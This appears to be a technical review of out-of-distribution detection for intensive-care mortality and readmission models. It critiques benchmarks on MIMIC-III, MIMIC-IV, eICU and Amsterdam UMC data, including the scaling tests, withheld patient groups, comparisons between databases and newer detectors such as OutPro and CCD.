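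A logistic regression with one feature, x, and a predicted risk of 1/(1 + e^(2 − 0.5x)) can produce the effect. A patient with x = 1 has a risk of 18%, so the first uncertainty score is 0.18. Multiplying x by 10 raises the risk to 95% and lowers the uncertainty to 0.05, and multiplying it by 100 leaves almost no uncertainty. A patient with x = −1 has a risk of 7.6%, and a tenfold error lowers it to 0.09%. Uncertainty is highest at x = 4, where the risk is 50%, so a mild error can make a patient look more uncertain. A large error pushes the risk close to 0% or 100%. Uncorrupted patients keep their moderate risks, so they score as more novel than the corrupted ones and the AUROC drops below chance.

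Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that neural networks with ReLU units behave in the same way far from the data. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region its output is a linear function, f(x) = Vx + a, with one row of V for each class. As a patient's values x are multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx eventually enters one region and never leaves it, because the regions are convex and finite in number. There, the difference between the scores of the two classes grows in proportion to α, unless the two rows of V are identical, so the predicted probability of one class tends to 1. Recalibrating the network by dividing its scores by a constant only makes this happen further out.

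Ulmer and colleagues describe decision regions as open-ended. Training sets the boundary between death and survival among the patients in the data, but the regions on either side extend indefinitely into areas with no patients.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, adapted the proof to the scaling test, where only one coordinate grows. Their main condition is that V has no zero entries in the region where the path ends. On a toy dataset, about 6.3% of the plotted points violated this condition. They also proved that, for an ensemble of such networks, each of the four uncertainty measures converges to a fixed value as the coordinate grows.

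The theorem does not imply that every ensemble fails, because the fixed value can be high. If five networks all end up at a predicted risk of 1, their mean is 1 and every measure gives zero uncertainty. If three end up at 1 and two at 0, the entropy is about 0.67, close to its maximum, and the ensemble would flag the record. Networks trained on the same patients will usually have learned the same direction for an important feature, so they tend to reach the same extreme. Averaging then only widens the uncertain strip around the boundary, where the networks differ slightly. Anchoring encourages the networks to differ, which fits the anchored ensemble's better result, although its mortality AUROC was about 0.01 lower than the plain ensemble's. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that the variety in Bayes-by-backprop came from poor fitting.

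*BEDS-Bench* (2021), a benchmark built partly in response to this work, includes an extreme example in which models were trained on newborns in MIMIC-III and the entropy of their predictions was used to detect adults as unfamiliar. A plain neural network had a detection AUROC of 0.000, while a Gaussian process, whose predictions depend on similarity to the training cases, had 0.999. The patients were the same for both models, so the scores depended on how each model happened to extrapolate.

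High confidence on an impossible value can also be sensible. Meijerink and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that risk rises with body temperature. Nobody has a temperature of 100 °C, but if the model must make a prediction for that value, a very high risk is reasonable. The mistake is to take the confident prediction as a sign that the patient resembles those in the training data.

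### Withholding patient groups

The table lists the eleven groups that Ulmer and colleagues withheld in MIMIC-III and each group's size relative to the full cohort. It also gives the share of the 588 data columns whose average differed between the group and the remaining patients at p < 0.01 on Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread. The last column gives an anchored ensemble's AUROC for predicting mortality in the withheld group.

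| Withheld group | Size in MIMIC-III | Columns that differ, MIMIC-III | Columns that differ, eICU | Mortality AUROC, MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 14.6% | 69.9% | none tested | 0.47 |
| Elective admissions | 13.4% | 64.5% | 81.3% | 0.86 |
| Emergency or urgent admissions | 86.6% | 59.4% | 61.7% | 0.71 |
| Acute or unspecified kidney failure | 20.2% | 57.1% | 75.3% | 0.77 |
| Hypertension with complications | 10.8% | 51.4% | 38.6% | 0.80 |
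| Black patients | 9.5% | 50.5% | 52.2% | 0.84 |
| Epilepsy and convulsions | 4.6% | 40.5% | 59.9% | 0.82 |
| Thyroid disorders | 8.2% | 39.1% | 39.0% | 0.81 |
| White patients | 71.2% | 33.0% | 51.7% | 0.80 |
| Women | 45.0% | 31.5% | 49.7% | 0.82 |
| Men | 55.0% | 29.9% | 49.7% | 0.83 |

Newborns were the only group the models could tell apart. Confidence-based scores failed on all the others, and the autoencoder and PPCA also did poorly, though less so. The gap was widest for elective (planned) admissions, where some uncertainty scores did much worse than guessing.

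The theorems about distant inputs explain little of this, because women and patients with thyroid disease are not far from the training data. The low death rate is a better explanation. When about 13% of patients die, most predicted risks are below 50%, and in that range a single network's uncertainty rises with the predicted risk. The novelty score then mainly ranks patients by how ill they seem. In this cohort, 3.4% of elective patients died, compared with 14.8% of emergency patients. A model that correctly gives elective patients low risks will therefore also label them as familiar, even if it has never seen one. *BEDS-Bench* raises the same ambiguity with the example of a 40% predicted risk in a population where 10% die, which has nearly maximum entropy but is also a strong warning of death.

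The t-tests are weak evidence that the groups differ enough to detect. With roughly 11,600 men and 9,500 women, a difference of about 0.036 standard deviations in a column's average is enough for p < 0.01, but a detector using that column alone would have an AUROC of about 0.51. In the larger eICU cohort, a difference of about 0.027 standard deviations is enough, which may partly explain why the share of columns that differ significantly between men and women rises from about 30% to 50%. The columns also overlap heavily in what they measure, so a small difference in heart rate alone could make up to 42 of them significant, or 7% of the total.

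The share of differing columns does not predict whether the models will detect a group either. Elective patients in eICU differed from the rest in 81% of columns, compared with 70% for newborns in MIMIC-III, yet the models failed to separate the elective patients. Ulmer and colleagues plotted these patients in two dimensions and found them scattered among the others. A t-test can also miss a difference, because it examines one column at a time and would not detect an unusual combination of ordinary values.

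The diagnoses are poor stand-ins for a new disease. Ulmer and colleagues motivate their work with COVID-19, whose patients had new combinations of symptoms, but thyroid disorders and long-standing hypertension are familiar background conditions in many intensive-care patients. The 14 variables also leave out tests that would reveal some of the diagnoses, such as creatinine for kidney failure and thyroid hormones for thyroid disease. A detector that receives only bedside measurements could miss these patients even if it works well.

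The results on newborns show that the loose definition of covariate shift also covers concept shift. Most models had a mortality AUROC between 0.34 and 0.38 on newborns, so they tended to give higher risks to the babies who survived than to those who died. A change in p(x) alone can make a model inaccurate, but a reversed ranking suggests concept shift, in which the same measurements carry a different meaning. For example, a heart rate of 140 is alarming in an adult at rest but normal in a newborn, for whom a falling rate is often the danger sign.

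The newborn result also depends on the set-up. In *BEDS-Bench*, models trained on MIMIC-III adults and tested on newborns had mortality AUROCs from 0.122 to 0.946, depending on the algorithm. The models' inputs were mostly yes-or-no indicators of which codes appeared in the first 24 hours. About 0.5% of newborns in that benchmark died. If the roughly 3,100 newborns in Ulmer and colleagues' test died at a similar rate, the results for that group are based on about 15 deaths.

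### Emergency admissions

Ulmer and colleagues use emergency admissions to show the danger of a detector that misses a group. When they trained models on elective patients only, the mortality AUROC on emergency patients was 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for models trained on the full cohort and tested on a general sample. The uncertainty scores gave almost no warning. A hospital using such a model would discover the problem only after enough patients had died or been discharged to measure the drop in performance.

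The experiment cannot separate the effect of the change in population from the effect of having fewer deaths to learn from. Emergency patients make up 86.6% of the cohort, so withholding them leaves 2,840 elective stays, with about 97 deaths compared with about 2,800 in the full cohort. A model trained on so few deaths will predict poorly for most patients, including elective ones.

The eICU results suggest that the amount of remaining training data is an important factor. Only 2.8% of patients in the eICU cohort were recorded as emergency or urgent, so withholding them hardly reduced the training data, and the recalibrated network still reached a mortality AUROC of 0.82. A fairer test would compare two models on emergency patients, one trained on 2,840 stays drawn from all admissions and the other on the 2,840 elective stays. Ulmer and colleagues did not run this comparison.

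The failure to flag these patients is also less general than the example suggests, because Meijerink and colleagues had found the reverse on the same MIMIC-III stays. Their ensembles detected emergency admissions more clearly than any other group, and on most groups higher uncertainty went with worse mortality prediction. They concluded that ensembles seemed to give higher uncertainty where prediction failed to carry over, which they considered probably the most important property. Their models differed in several ways, including the use of class weighting, which makes errors on patients who die count for more during training and so raises the predicted risks. With higher predicted risks, entropy no longer ranks patients mainly by how ill they are. Class weighting is only a plausible cause of the disagreement, since the two studies also used different numbers of variables and different network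 sizes.

### One database as OOD for the other

In the third test, Ulmer and colleagues trained on one database and treated all of the other as OOD. The autoencoder and PPCA detected the change best in both directions. Among the confidence-based methods, Bayes-by-backprop and the anchored ensemble did well when the models were trained on MIMIC-III and tested on eICU, and MC dropout and the bootstrapped ensemble improved slightly. None of these gains appeared in the reverse direction, so Ulmer and colleagues attributed them to quirks of the training data and the particular networks.

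Ulmer and colleagues plotted the patients in two dimensions using t-SNE, and the two databases appeared as almost completely separate groups. t-SNE keeps similar patients close together but does not preserve distances between distant groups, so a clean gap on the plot does not establish an equally clean gap across the 588 columns. The density models' good detection results are stronger evidence that the databases differ.

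It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the patients. MIMIC-III and eICU went through separate extraction programs, according to the documentation of *ehr ood detection*, the code published by Pacmed Labs, the research group at the Amsterdam company where Ulmer and colleagues worked. If one program keeps more readings per hour than the other, the 98 columns that count measurements will differ for nearly every patient. Blood pressure may also have been recorded differently. The eICU fields for systolic and diastolic pressure are labelled "invasive", meaning a reading from a line in an artery, but the MIMIC-III fields are not. Staff place an arterial line only in some patients, and the preprocessing filled missing values with the average. A density model could separate the databases by such differences in the data, whatever the patients were like.

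Mortality prediction, however, was no worse on the other database, and most models ranked patients slightly better there than on their own. Ulmer and colleagues do not explain why. They report only the AUROC for this comparison, so the predicted risks could still have been too high or too low at the other hospitals.

### Whether a group that overlaps the rest is OOD

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes a common assumption in the OOD literature that familiar and unfamiliar data are clearly distinct in some set of features, for instance with little or no overlap. Data from men and women in intensive care do not meet this assumption. On this view, Ulmer and colleagues tested the detectors on a difference that is mostly absent, so their results do not show that the detectors fail.

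Overlap puts a ceiling on every detector, however clever. Let T be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share nothing. For any threshold, the share of OOD patients that a detector flags can exceed the share of ordinary patients it flags by at most T. The area under its curve is then at most

AUROC ≤ ½ + T − T²/2.

If the withheld group shares 80% of its distribution with the training patients, T is 0.2 and no detector can score above 0.68. With 50% overlap, the limit is 0.875. A low score is the detector's fault only if it is well below this limit, which Ulmer and colleagues did not estimate for their groups. They could have trained a classifier on labelled examples of both groups to estimate how much the groups differ.

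The definition of OOD also makes the task harder, because it depends on which group a patient comes from. If the training data contain no women, a woman is OOD even if her 588 numbers exactly match those of a man in the training set. A score computed only from those numbers can't tell the two apart, and there seems to be little reason why it should. The model will predict the same risk for both, and that prediction is wrong for her only if the same measurements imply a different outcome in women.

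Ulmer and colleagues have a good reply. The groups they withheld are the kinds of patients a hospital does receive, whether or not they look different from earlier patients. Heavy overlap is therefore part of the clinical problem, and a method that works only on well-separated data will be of little use in a hospital. The emergency admissions strengthen this reply, because they were hard to separate from the training patients and predictions for them were still worse.

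The reply works only for groups on which the model predicts less well. *BEDS-Bench* makes this objection to Ulmer and colleagues. Logistic regression trained on men in MIMIC-III had a mortality AUROC of 0.765 on other men and 0.781 on women, and its predicted risks were about equally accurate for both. Across seven algorithms trained on men, the detection AUROC for women was between 0.492 and 0.498. If a model predicts as well for women as for men, there is no reason for it to be less confident about women.

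Two other definitions of OOD depend on the model. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives an alternative to its main definition, in which OOD inputs are those to which a model cannot or does not want to generalise. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) discusses a measurable version, in which a set of inputs is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user sets. Accuracy suits this task badly, since predicting that everyone survives is already right for 87% of the MIMIC-III stays, but mortality AUROC can take its place. With an AUROC threshold of 0.80, newborns, emergency admissions and patients with kidney failure would be OOD for the anchored ensemble, while women, men, Black patients and the whole of the other database would not.

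The low detection scores for sex and most of the diagnoses in the 2020 test therefore no longer count as failures, and the separation of the two databases no longer counts as a success. The missed emergency admissions are still a failure, with the reservation about the small training set. The kidney failure result needs a similar reservation, because 21.7% of those patients died and their outcomes may be hard to predict even for a model trained on many of them.

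Guérin and colleagues point out that the rule applies to a set of inputs, so it cannot determine whether a particular patient is OOD, and that its answer changes with the model. The rule also requires outcomes. Researchers can use it to decide which groups a detector should flag in a benchmark, but the detector itself has to work from the measurements alone.

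## Twenty-four detectors on eICU and MIMIC-IV

Ulmer and colleagues compared uncertainty scores with only two density models. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran the same three kinds of test with 24 detectors, on a larger eICU cohort and on MIMIC-IV. They found that the best detectors almost always flag patients from another database but seldom flag those from a withheld group. The figures below come from the 2023 preprint; the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* published a journal version in 2025.

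### Patients, networks and OOD sets

The MIMIC-IV cohort has 18,180 patients and a death rate of 12.57%, nearly twice that of the eICU cohort. For eICU, Azizmalayeri and colleagues used the same 14 bedside variables (588 columns) as the 2020 test and added age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. For MIMIC-IV, they dropped inspired oxygen and the four coma-scale entries because most patients had no record of them. They used the remaining nine variables (378 columns), plus age, sex, type of admission and first care unit. When they used one database as the OOD set for the other, they gave the detectors only the 378 columns, age and sex, which both databases contain.

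Seven of the detectors are density models and the other 17 are post-hoc. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried each post-hoc detector on three types of network trained to predict death, which makes 58 combinations when the density models are included. A plain network passes the row through one layer after another. A ResNet also adds each block's input to its output. An FT-Transformer turns every column into a vector and lets the columns influence one another through attention. The transformer predicted death best, with an AUROC of 0.891 on eICU and 0.801 on MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.857 and 0.756 for the plain network.

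In the scaling test, Azizmalayeri and colleagues averaged results over 100 repetitions with different features. For the near-OOD tests, they split each database by a characteristic that does not change during the stay, trained on one part and treated the rest as OOD. The table gives the autoencoder's result on every split.

| Database | Training patients (ID) | Detection AUROC | Ordinary patients flagged when 95% of OOD patients are |
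|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Older than 70 | 0.500 | 94% |
| eICU | Women | 0.510 | 95% |
| eICU | White | 0.551 | 93% |
| eICU | Black | 0.474 | 96% |
| MIMIC-IV | Older than 70 | 0.568 | 91% |
| MIMIC-IV | Women | 0.502 | 94% |
| MIMIC-IV | Surgery on the day of admission | 0.631 | 94% |
| MIMIC-IV | Cardiovascular intensive care unit | 0.794 | 73% |

Random guessing would flag 95% of ordinary patients (last column), so only the result for the cardiovascular unit differs much from chance.

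Azizmalayeri and colleagues motivate the age split with a model developed mostly on young people and then used on the elderly, but they do the reverse, training on the elderly and testing on the young. If older patients' measurements vary more, younger patients will fall well inside the training data, and a detector based on unusual values will not flag them. Training on the young might have given a higher score.

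### How five of the detectors work

The earlier blood-pressure example, in which systolic and diastolic readings have a correlation of 0.9, shows how the main scores differ. Patient A is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both readings, and patient B is 1.5 above on systolic and 1.5 below on diastolic.

For an autoencoder with encoder g and decoder h, the novelty score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − h(g(x))‖². Suppose the autoencoder is linear and encodes each patient as one number. That number will be the average of the two pressures, because they usually move together. The autoencoder rebuilds patient A with an error of 0. It rebuilds patient B as an average patient, with an error of 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5.

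PPCA uses the same compression but treats it as a probability model, x = Wz + μ + ε, where z is a short vector of standard normal numbers, W maps them to the columns and ε is independent noise with variance σ². The rows then follow a normal distribution with covariance C = WWᵀ + σ²I, and the score rises with the squared Mahalanobis distance from earlier, (x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ), which was 2.4 for patient A and 45 for patient B. Patient C is an impossible 15 standard deviations above average on both readings. The linear autoencoder reconstructs this patient without error, while PPCA gives a distance of 237.

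A normalising flow drops the assumption that the data are normal. It learns a reversible transformation from the row x to a vector z that does follow a standard normal distribution, and calculates the density of x from that of z:

log p(x) = log φ(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The last term corrects for how the transformation stretches or squeezes space. A common design transforms one column at a time, given the columns before it. For the two pressures, z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = (x₂ − 0.9x₁)/0.436, where 0.436 is the standard deviation of diastolic pressure once systolic pressure is known. The sum z₁² + z₂² is again 2.4 for patient A and 45 for patient B. A real flow replaces the fixed numbers 0.9 and 0.436 with the outputs of neural networks, so it can model curved and skewed relations that PPCA cannot.

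The Mahalanobis detector measures distance inside the network that predicts death. It records the values h(x) in the network's last hidden layer for every training patient, and computes one mean for the patients who died, one for those who survived, and a shared covariance Σ. The score of a new patient is the squared distance to the nearer of the two means:

min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

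The detector can only use information that the network keeps up to that layer. If the network has learned to ignore a column because it doesn't help predict death, the detector will miss shifts in that column.

The maximum softmax probability detector uses the simplest confidence-based score, the probability of the less likely outcome. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also included several refinements of it developed for image recognition, but some of them change little when there are only two outcomes. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the network's log-odds z by a positive constant T. The likelier outcome then has probability 1/(1 + e^(−|z|/T)), which rises with |z| for any T, so the patients stay in the same order. In the eICU test against MIMIC-IV, the softmax score and four related scores on the plain network all had detection AUROCs between 0.512 and 0.514. The benchmark therefore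 tests fewer than 24 distinct ideas.

### Detection results

The table gives detection AUROCs for these five methods, with the database named in each column as the training data.

| Detector | eICU: patients from MIMIC-IV | eICU: other ethnic groups | eICU: feature × 10 | eICU: feature × 1,000 | MIMIC-IV: patients from eICU | MIMIC-IV: other care units | MIMIC-IV: feature × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
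| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.551 | 0.805 | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.866 |
| PPCA | 0.967 | 0.591 | 0.807 | 0.897 | 0.998 | 0.751 | 0.866 |
| Normalising flow | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.702 | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.318 | 0.757 |
| Mahalanobis, plain network | 0.843 | 0.568 | 0.685 | 0.892 | 0.989 | 0.680 | 0.847 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 0.969 | 0.584 | 0.744 | 0.913 | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.854 |
| Softmax, plain network | 0.512 | 0.471 | 0.405 | 0.142 | 0.134 | 0.660 | 0.218 |
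| Softmax, ResNet | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.494 | 0.168 | 0.195 | 0.650 | 0.231 |
| Softmax, FT-Transformer | 0.743 | 0.484 | 0.509 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.776 | 0.629 |

Under scaling, the softmax scores of the plain network and the ResNet fall far below chance because of the same overconfidence found in the 2020 test. The Mahalanobis detector reaches about 0.9 on the same networks, so the corrupted value does affect their internal representations, but the final conversion to a probability obscures it. Detectors attached to a classifier can therefore work, contrary to the impression from earlier work that they generally fail. On the ResNet, the Mahalanobis detector matches the density models. The residual connections may help by carrying more of the original row to the last layer, although Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not test this.

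The softmax score gives 0.512 for a plain network trained on eICU and tested against MIMIC-IV, but 0.134 for one trained on MIMIC-IV and tested against eICU. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that eICU's many hospitals make a network less overconfident. The difference in death rates also widens the gap, because a softmax score mostly ranks patients by predicted risk and eICU patients are at lower risk than MIMIC-IV patients. That difference alone can hardly produce a value as low as 0.134.

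The transformer's softmax score never fell clearly below chance in the tests between databases, and it improved as the scaling factor grew. On a two-dimensional toy problem, though, the transformer's confidence rose in some directions away from the data and fell in others. The transformer predicted death best but was not the best basis for a detector, which contradicts a claim from image research that better classifiers make better detectors.

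Even the best detectors reach only about 0.9 when a feature is multiplied by 1,000, whereas the constructed case with 100 independent features reached 0.999. This is probably because many of the entries are zero, so multiplying them by 1,000 leaves the record unchanged. For example, the standard deviation of a time window with one reading is zero, and the first 10% of a 48-hour record lasts less than five hours, in which staff may measure blood pH once. If a share q of the corrupted rows are identical to the originals, a detector ranks those rows correctly only half the time, so no detector can exceed 1 − q/2 on average. The best score on eICU, 0.915, would be the ceiling if 17% of the rows were unchanged. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that scaling guarantees a clear difference, and take the modest results at a factor of 10 as evidence that detectors have room to improve. Unchanged rows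 would account for part of the shortfall.

When trained on eICU, the flow separates MIMIC-IV from eICU perfectly, but when trained on cardiovascular patients, it gives most patients from other care units a lower novelty score than the patients it trained on. A density score can do this when the new group varies less than the training group. In the constructed case with 100 independent features, a new group with the same averages but standard deviations 5% smaller would give the simple distance detector an AUROC of about 0.30. The autoencoder scores only what its compression loses, so it can rank the same patients the opposite way, as it does here with an AUROC of 0.794.

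Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that heavy overlap between the groups may explain the near-OOD results. The preprint gives mortality AUROCs only for patients from each model's own database, so we can't tell whether the models predicted worse for the patients the detectors missed. In a doctoral thesis that includes a similar benchmark, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026) reports that prediction was worse for OOD patients in two other applications, comparing intensive care unit quality and predicting falls.

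### How far the three tests agree

A hospital choosing a detector might run the easiest test, multiplying a feature by a factor, and hope that the winner also recognises unfamiliar patients. Spearman's rank correlation, calculated here from the published AUROCs, shows how well that would work. It is 1 if two tests rank the detectors identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The calculation uses the ResNet version of the 17 post-hoc detectors and a scaling factor of 1,000. The withheld groups are defined by ethnicity in eICU, with training on white patients, and by care unit in MIMIC-IV. The columns headed "12" include only the density models and the five post-hoc detectors that measure distances.

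| Tests compared | eICU, all 24 | eICU, 12 | MIMIC-IV, all 24 | MIMIC-IV, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other database and scaling | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Other database and withheld group | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Scaling and withheld group | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Across all 24 detectors the tests agree fairly well, mostly because the confidence-based scores rank near the bottom on every test. Scaling is good at identifying those weak detectors. Among the other 12, which are the ones a hospital would consider, a detector's rank under scaling is a poor guide to its rank on a withheld ethnic group in eICU. SHE, a detector that compares a patient's network features with stored patterns for each outcome, tied with one other for first under scaling in eICU but scored 0.505 on ethnicity. The flow ranked first on ethnicity and tenth on scaling.

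Some of the disagreement is noise. The 12 detectors' scores on ethnicity lie between 0.443 and 0.611, and several vary by 0.01 or 0.02 between runs, so neighbours in the ranking could easily swap places. This does not justify the scaling test, because a hospital has little use for a ranking of detectors that are all close to guessing.

Results on the far-OOD test, which uses another database, agree better with results on the withheld groups, but the detectors that score best on it are not safe choices either. The flow has the best score of the 24 detectors on eICU's far-OOD test and the worst on MIMIC-IV's care units.

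### What separates the two databases

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that detection appears to be almost solved for far-OOD data. As in the 2020 test, though, part of the difference between the databases may come from the records rather than the patients. The databases again went through separate preparation programs, and only eICU's systolic and diastolic pressures are labelled as invasive. If one program fills in a missing variable with a typical value, for example, that variable's minimum, maximum and mean are equal in every window and its standard deviation is zero, which rarely happens with real readings.

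Of the 378 shared columns, 63 are counts of measurements, which reflect staff habits and software. Suppose the databases differed only in these counts, each by one standard deviation. For example, staff might record an average of 58 heart rates per stay in one database and 48 in the other, with a standard deviation of 10. The simple distance detector from the constructed case would then score the new patients 63 points higher on average. The difference in score between a new patient and an original one would have a standard deviation of 42, so the AUROC would be about 0.93. If the counts differed by half as much, the AUROC would be about 0.65. These figures are only a rough guide because real counts are correlated with one another, but they show that working habits alone could account for much of the published scores.

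The databases also differ clinically, as the death rates suggest. A hospital that installs a model trained elsewhere would face clinical and recording differences together. Detecting a change in recording is useful, because a model can go wrong when the numbers mean something else. But the hospital would learn of such a change from the first day's data, without needing to score each patient for it. The high AUROC also does not show that the detector would later notice a new kind of patient whose records pass through the same software.

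Two experiments that the preprint does not include would help to separate the explanations. Leaving the 63 counts out of the shared columns would show how much the detectors depend on them. Training on some eICU hospitals and testing on others, with the same program for all of them, would keep the differences between hospitals and remove those between programs.

### Detectors from 2026

Newer detectors mostly address two weaknesses of this benchmark. Scores give columns irrelevant to the outcome as much weight as relevant ones, and a harmless difference between groups can look like a warning sign.

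Lu and Ishwaran (2026), in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, tackle irrelevant columns, and also extend detection from yes-or-no outcomes to continuous ones and survival times. Their detector, OutPro, starts from a random forest, a collection of decision trees fitted to the outcome. Each path through a tree is a rule, such as "age above 70 and tumour longer than 3 cm", that marks out a region of patients. The method has three steps:

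- It removes one condition at a time from a rule and checks whether the outcomes of the patients inside the region change. Variables whose removal makes a consistent difference form the set S, with a weight for each.
- For a new patient, it takes all the rules that apply, relaxes them in the same way, and finds the training patients who keep appearing in the enlarged regions. The K patients who appear often, and for many different variables, become the reference group.
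- The novelty score is the average distance from the new patient to that group, measured on the variables in S alone.

Ignoring irrelevant columns can make shifts in the relevant ones easier to detect. Suppose 10 of 100 independent features matter for the outcome, and a new group differs by 0.5 standard deviations on each of those 10. The distance detector has an AUROC of about 0.55 with all 100 features and about 0.64 with only the relevant 10. If the group differs only on the other 90, the restricted detector scores 0.5, as intended, because the prediction does not depend on them. However, the detector will also miss a shift in a variable that matters at the new hospital if the forest has left that variable out.

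Lu and Ishwaran tested detectors on simulated shifts in an artificial regression problem, 61 public regression datasets and five sets of gene measurements from cancer patients. In the artificial problem, they counted a shifted row as an anomaly only if a value left the range of the training data. The scaling test has no such rule, so it can count unchanged or still plausible rows as anomalies. On the public datasets, OutPro ranked first at detecting unusual combinations of values and values beyond the observed range, while older methods such as isolation forests did better when only the tails of a variable changed. All of these tests altered only the 10% of features that best predicted the outcome, which favours a detector designed to focus on those features.

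Lu and Ishwaran also applied OutPro to 6,142 people who had surgery for oesophageal adenocarcinoma, with 35 variables each. They withheld from training the patients with deep tumours and cancer in the lymph nodes who had at least a set number of nodes removed, and raised that number from 0 to 30. OutPro scored the withheld patients as less unusual as the number rose, which Lu and Ishwaran interpret as support for removing about 30 nodes. But the scores would probably fall anyway, because each increase moves similar patients from the withheld group into the training data. The case study also does not compare OutPro with other detectors or check whether the patients it flagged received worse predictions, so it provides little evidence that OutPro detects clinical shift.

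In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) work with tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. These networks are pretrained on synthetic tables and, given a table of labelled rows and a new row, predict the new row's outcome without further training. Every score from such a model reflects how closely a row resembles the given table, so a row from a new group, such as a new customer or patient, looks unfamiliar even if its outcome is of a known kind.

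Their remedy is to measure in advance how unfamiliar rows from a harmless new group look. CCD divides the labelled table by group into at most five parts, removes one part at a time and scores its rows against the rest. The scores of the removed rows form the reference distributions. For a new row, CCD calculates the model's confidence and three distances from the table, and converts each value into its position within the matching reference distribution. A distance that ranks removed rows above familiar rows with probability Ŝ gets a weight proportional to 1 − 2|Ŝ − ½|, so one with Ŝ = 0.7 counts 60% as much as one with Ŝ = 0.5. The confidence gets a weight a, the share of removed rows for which the model's confidence was still above 90%. With v for the combined distances and u for the confidence term, the final score is (v + au)/(1 + a).

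On 14 tables with real groups or time periods, CCD reached a mean detection AUROC of 0.818, against 0.744 for a nearest-neighbour detector tuned to tolerate new groups and 0.566 for softmax confidence. One table concerns dementia, but none tests a move between hospitals. For each table, the OOD rows come from an outcome class that Wu and colleagues withheld. By their definition, a detector should accept a new patient group with known outcomes. In the medical benchmark, detectors are supposed to flag such groups. Patients in both databases either die or survive, so the benchmark contains no unknown outcome for CCD to detect.

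Their comparison of test designs is still relevant to the eICU results. On six of the tables, all eight detectors they tried had AUROCs 0.05 to 0.16 higher when the ordinary test rows came from groups already in the training table than when they came from new groups. A benchmark that splits eICU at random gives detectors the same advantage, because its ordinary test patients come from hospitals that also supplied training patients. At a hospital outside the database, the detectors would probably raise more false alarms than the published figures imply.

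Nguyen and colleagues also built CALD, a 2026 detector for tabular foundation models. It evaluates a whole batch of rows instead of single patients. Their 14 datasets include data on heart disease and the readmission of people with diabetes, as well as image collections such as CIFAR-10.

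## Tests built from admission criteria: the Amsterdam readmission model

The earlier tests withheld groups of patients on whom a hospital would have been willing to train its model. Hospitals also treat patients for whom the developers never intended the model, and a study's exclusion criteria describe these patients. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) tested OOD detectors on such patients in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*.

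Zadorozhny and colleagues predict the risk that a patient leaving intensive care will return there or die within seven days. Pacmed, where two of the four researchers worked, sells a model for this task, Pacmed Critical, which helps doctors decide when to discharge patients. The data come from the intensive care unit of Amsterdam University Medical Center (Amsterdam UMC) and contain 58,142 rows from 15,753 patients, with one row per patient per day. The researchers kept 56 of the 5,269 available features, including 24-hour averages of vital signs and blood tests, coma and sedation scores, urine output and age. Doctors would consult the model only when they are already considering discharge, so it was trained only on each patient's last day in the unit. In this cohort, 4.9% of patients returned or died.

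### Two ways to build a test group

Zadorozhny and colleagues describe three kinds of clinically relevant OOD patients:

- patients outside static criteria, which concern fixed characteristics such as age group or race
- patients outside dynamic criteria, which concern a condition that can change within days, such as needing a ventilator or being far from discharge
- patients with a disease that is new or rare in the training data

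The simpler way to test a detector on such patients is to train it once on the eligible patients and then score the excluded ones. If there are too few excluded records, researchers can instead withhold a group of eligible patients and train a new detector without them, as Ulmer and colleagues did.

Scoring excluded patients leaves the training cohort intact, whereas withholding emergency admissions in the 2020 test also removed most of the deaths. There are often many excluded patients to score. De Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, evaluated Pacmed Critical at Leiden University Medical Center and excluded about 6,100 of some 16,100 admissions. The largest groups were 2,198 patients who moved to a medium-care unit and 1,980 who died in intensive care.

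The method can only test groups that the developers excluded. All the Amsterdam results come from dynamic criteria or a new disease. None covers age, sex or ethnicity, the kinds of group on which detectors did worst in the two earlier benchmarks.

Zadorozhny and colleagues compared six detectors. Three were the autoencoder, PPCA and the normalising flow. The others were:

- a variational autoencoder, which encodes each row as a range of possible codes instead of a single one
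- the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data are around a patient with how crowded they are around that patient's nearest neighbours
- DUE, which feeds a neural network's output into a Gaussian process and uses the spread of its predictions as the novelty score

The researchers left out ordinary confidence-based detectors because of the 2020 results. They also warn that a density model can flag patients as unfamiliar just because their outcome is rare. Only 4.9% of patients had the outcome, and a detector that flags those who will be readmitted would withhold predictions from the people who need them most. The researchers advise checking the scores of patients with the rarer outcome separately.

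### Explaining why a patient was flagged

A clinician who sees a warning will want to know what caused it. Zadorozhny and colleagues use SHAP, a method that divides a score among the features. Let v(S) be the average novelty score when the features in the set S take the patient's values and the remaining features take the values of random training patients. The contribution of feature j is the average, over all orders in which the features could be filled in, of

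v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S),

where S contains the features that come before j. The contributions add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average training patient's score.

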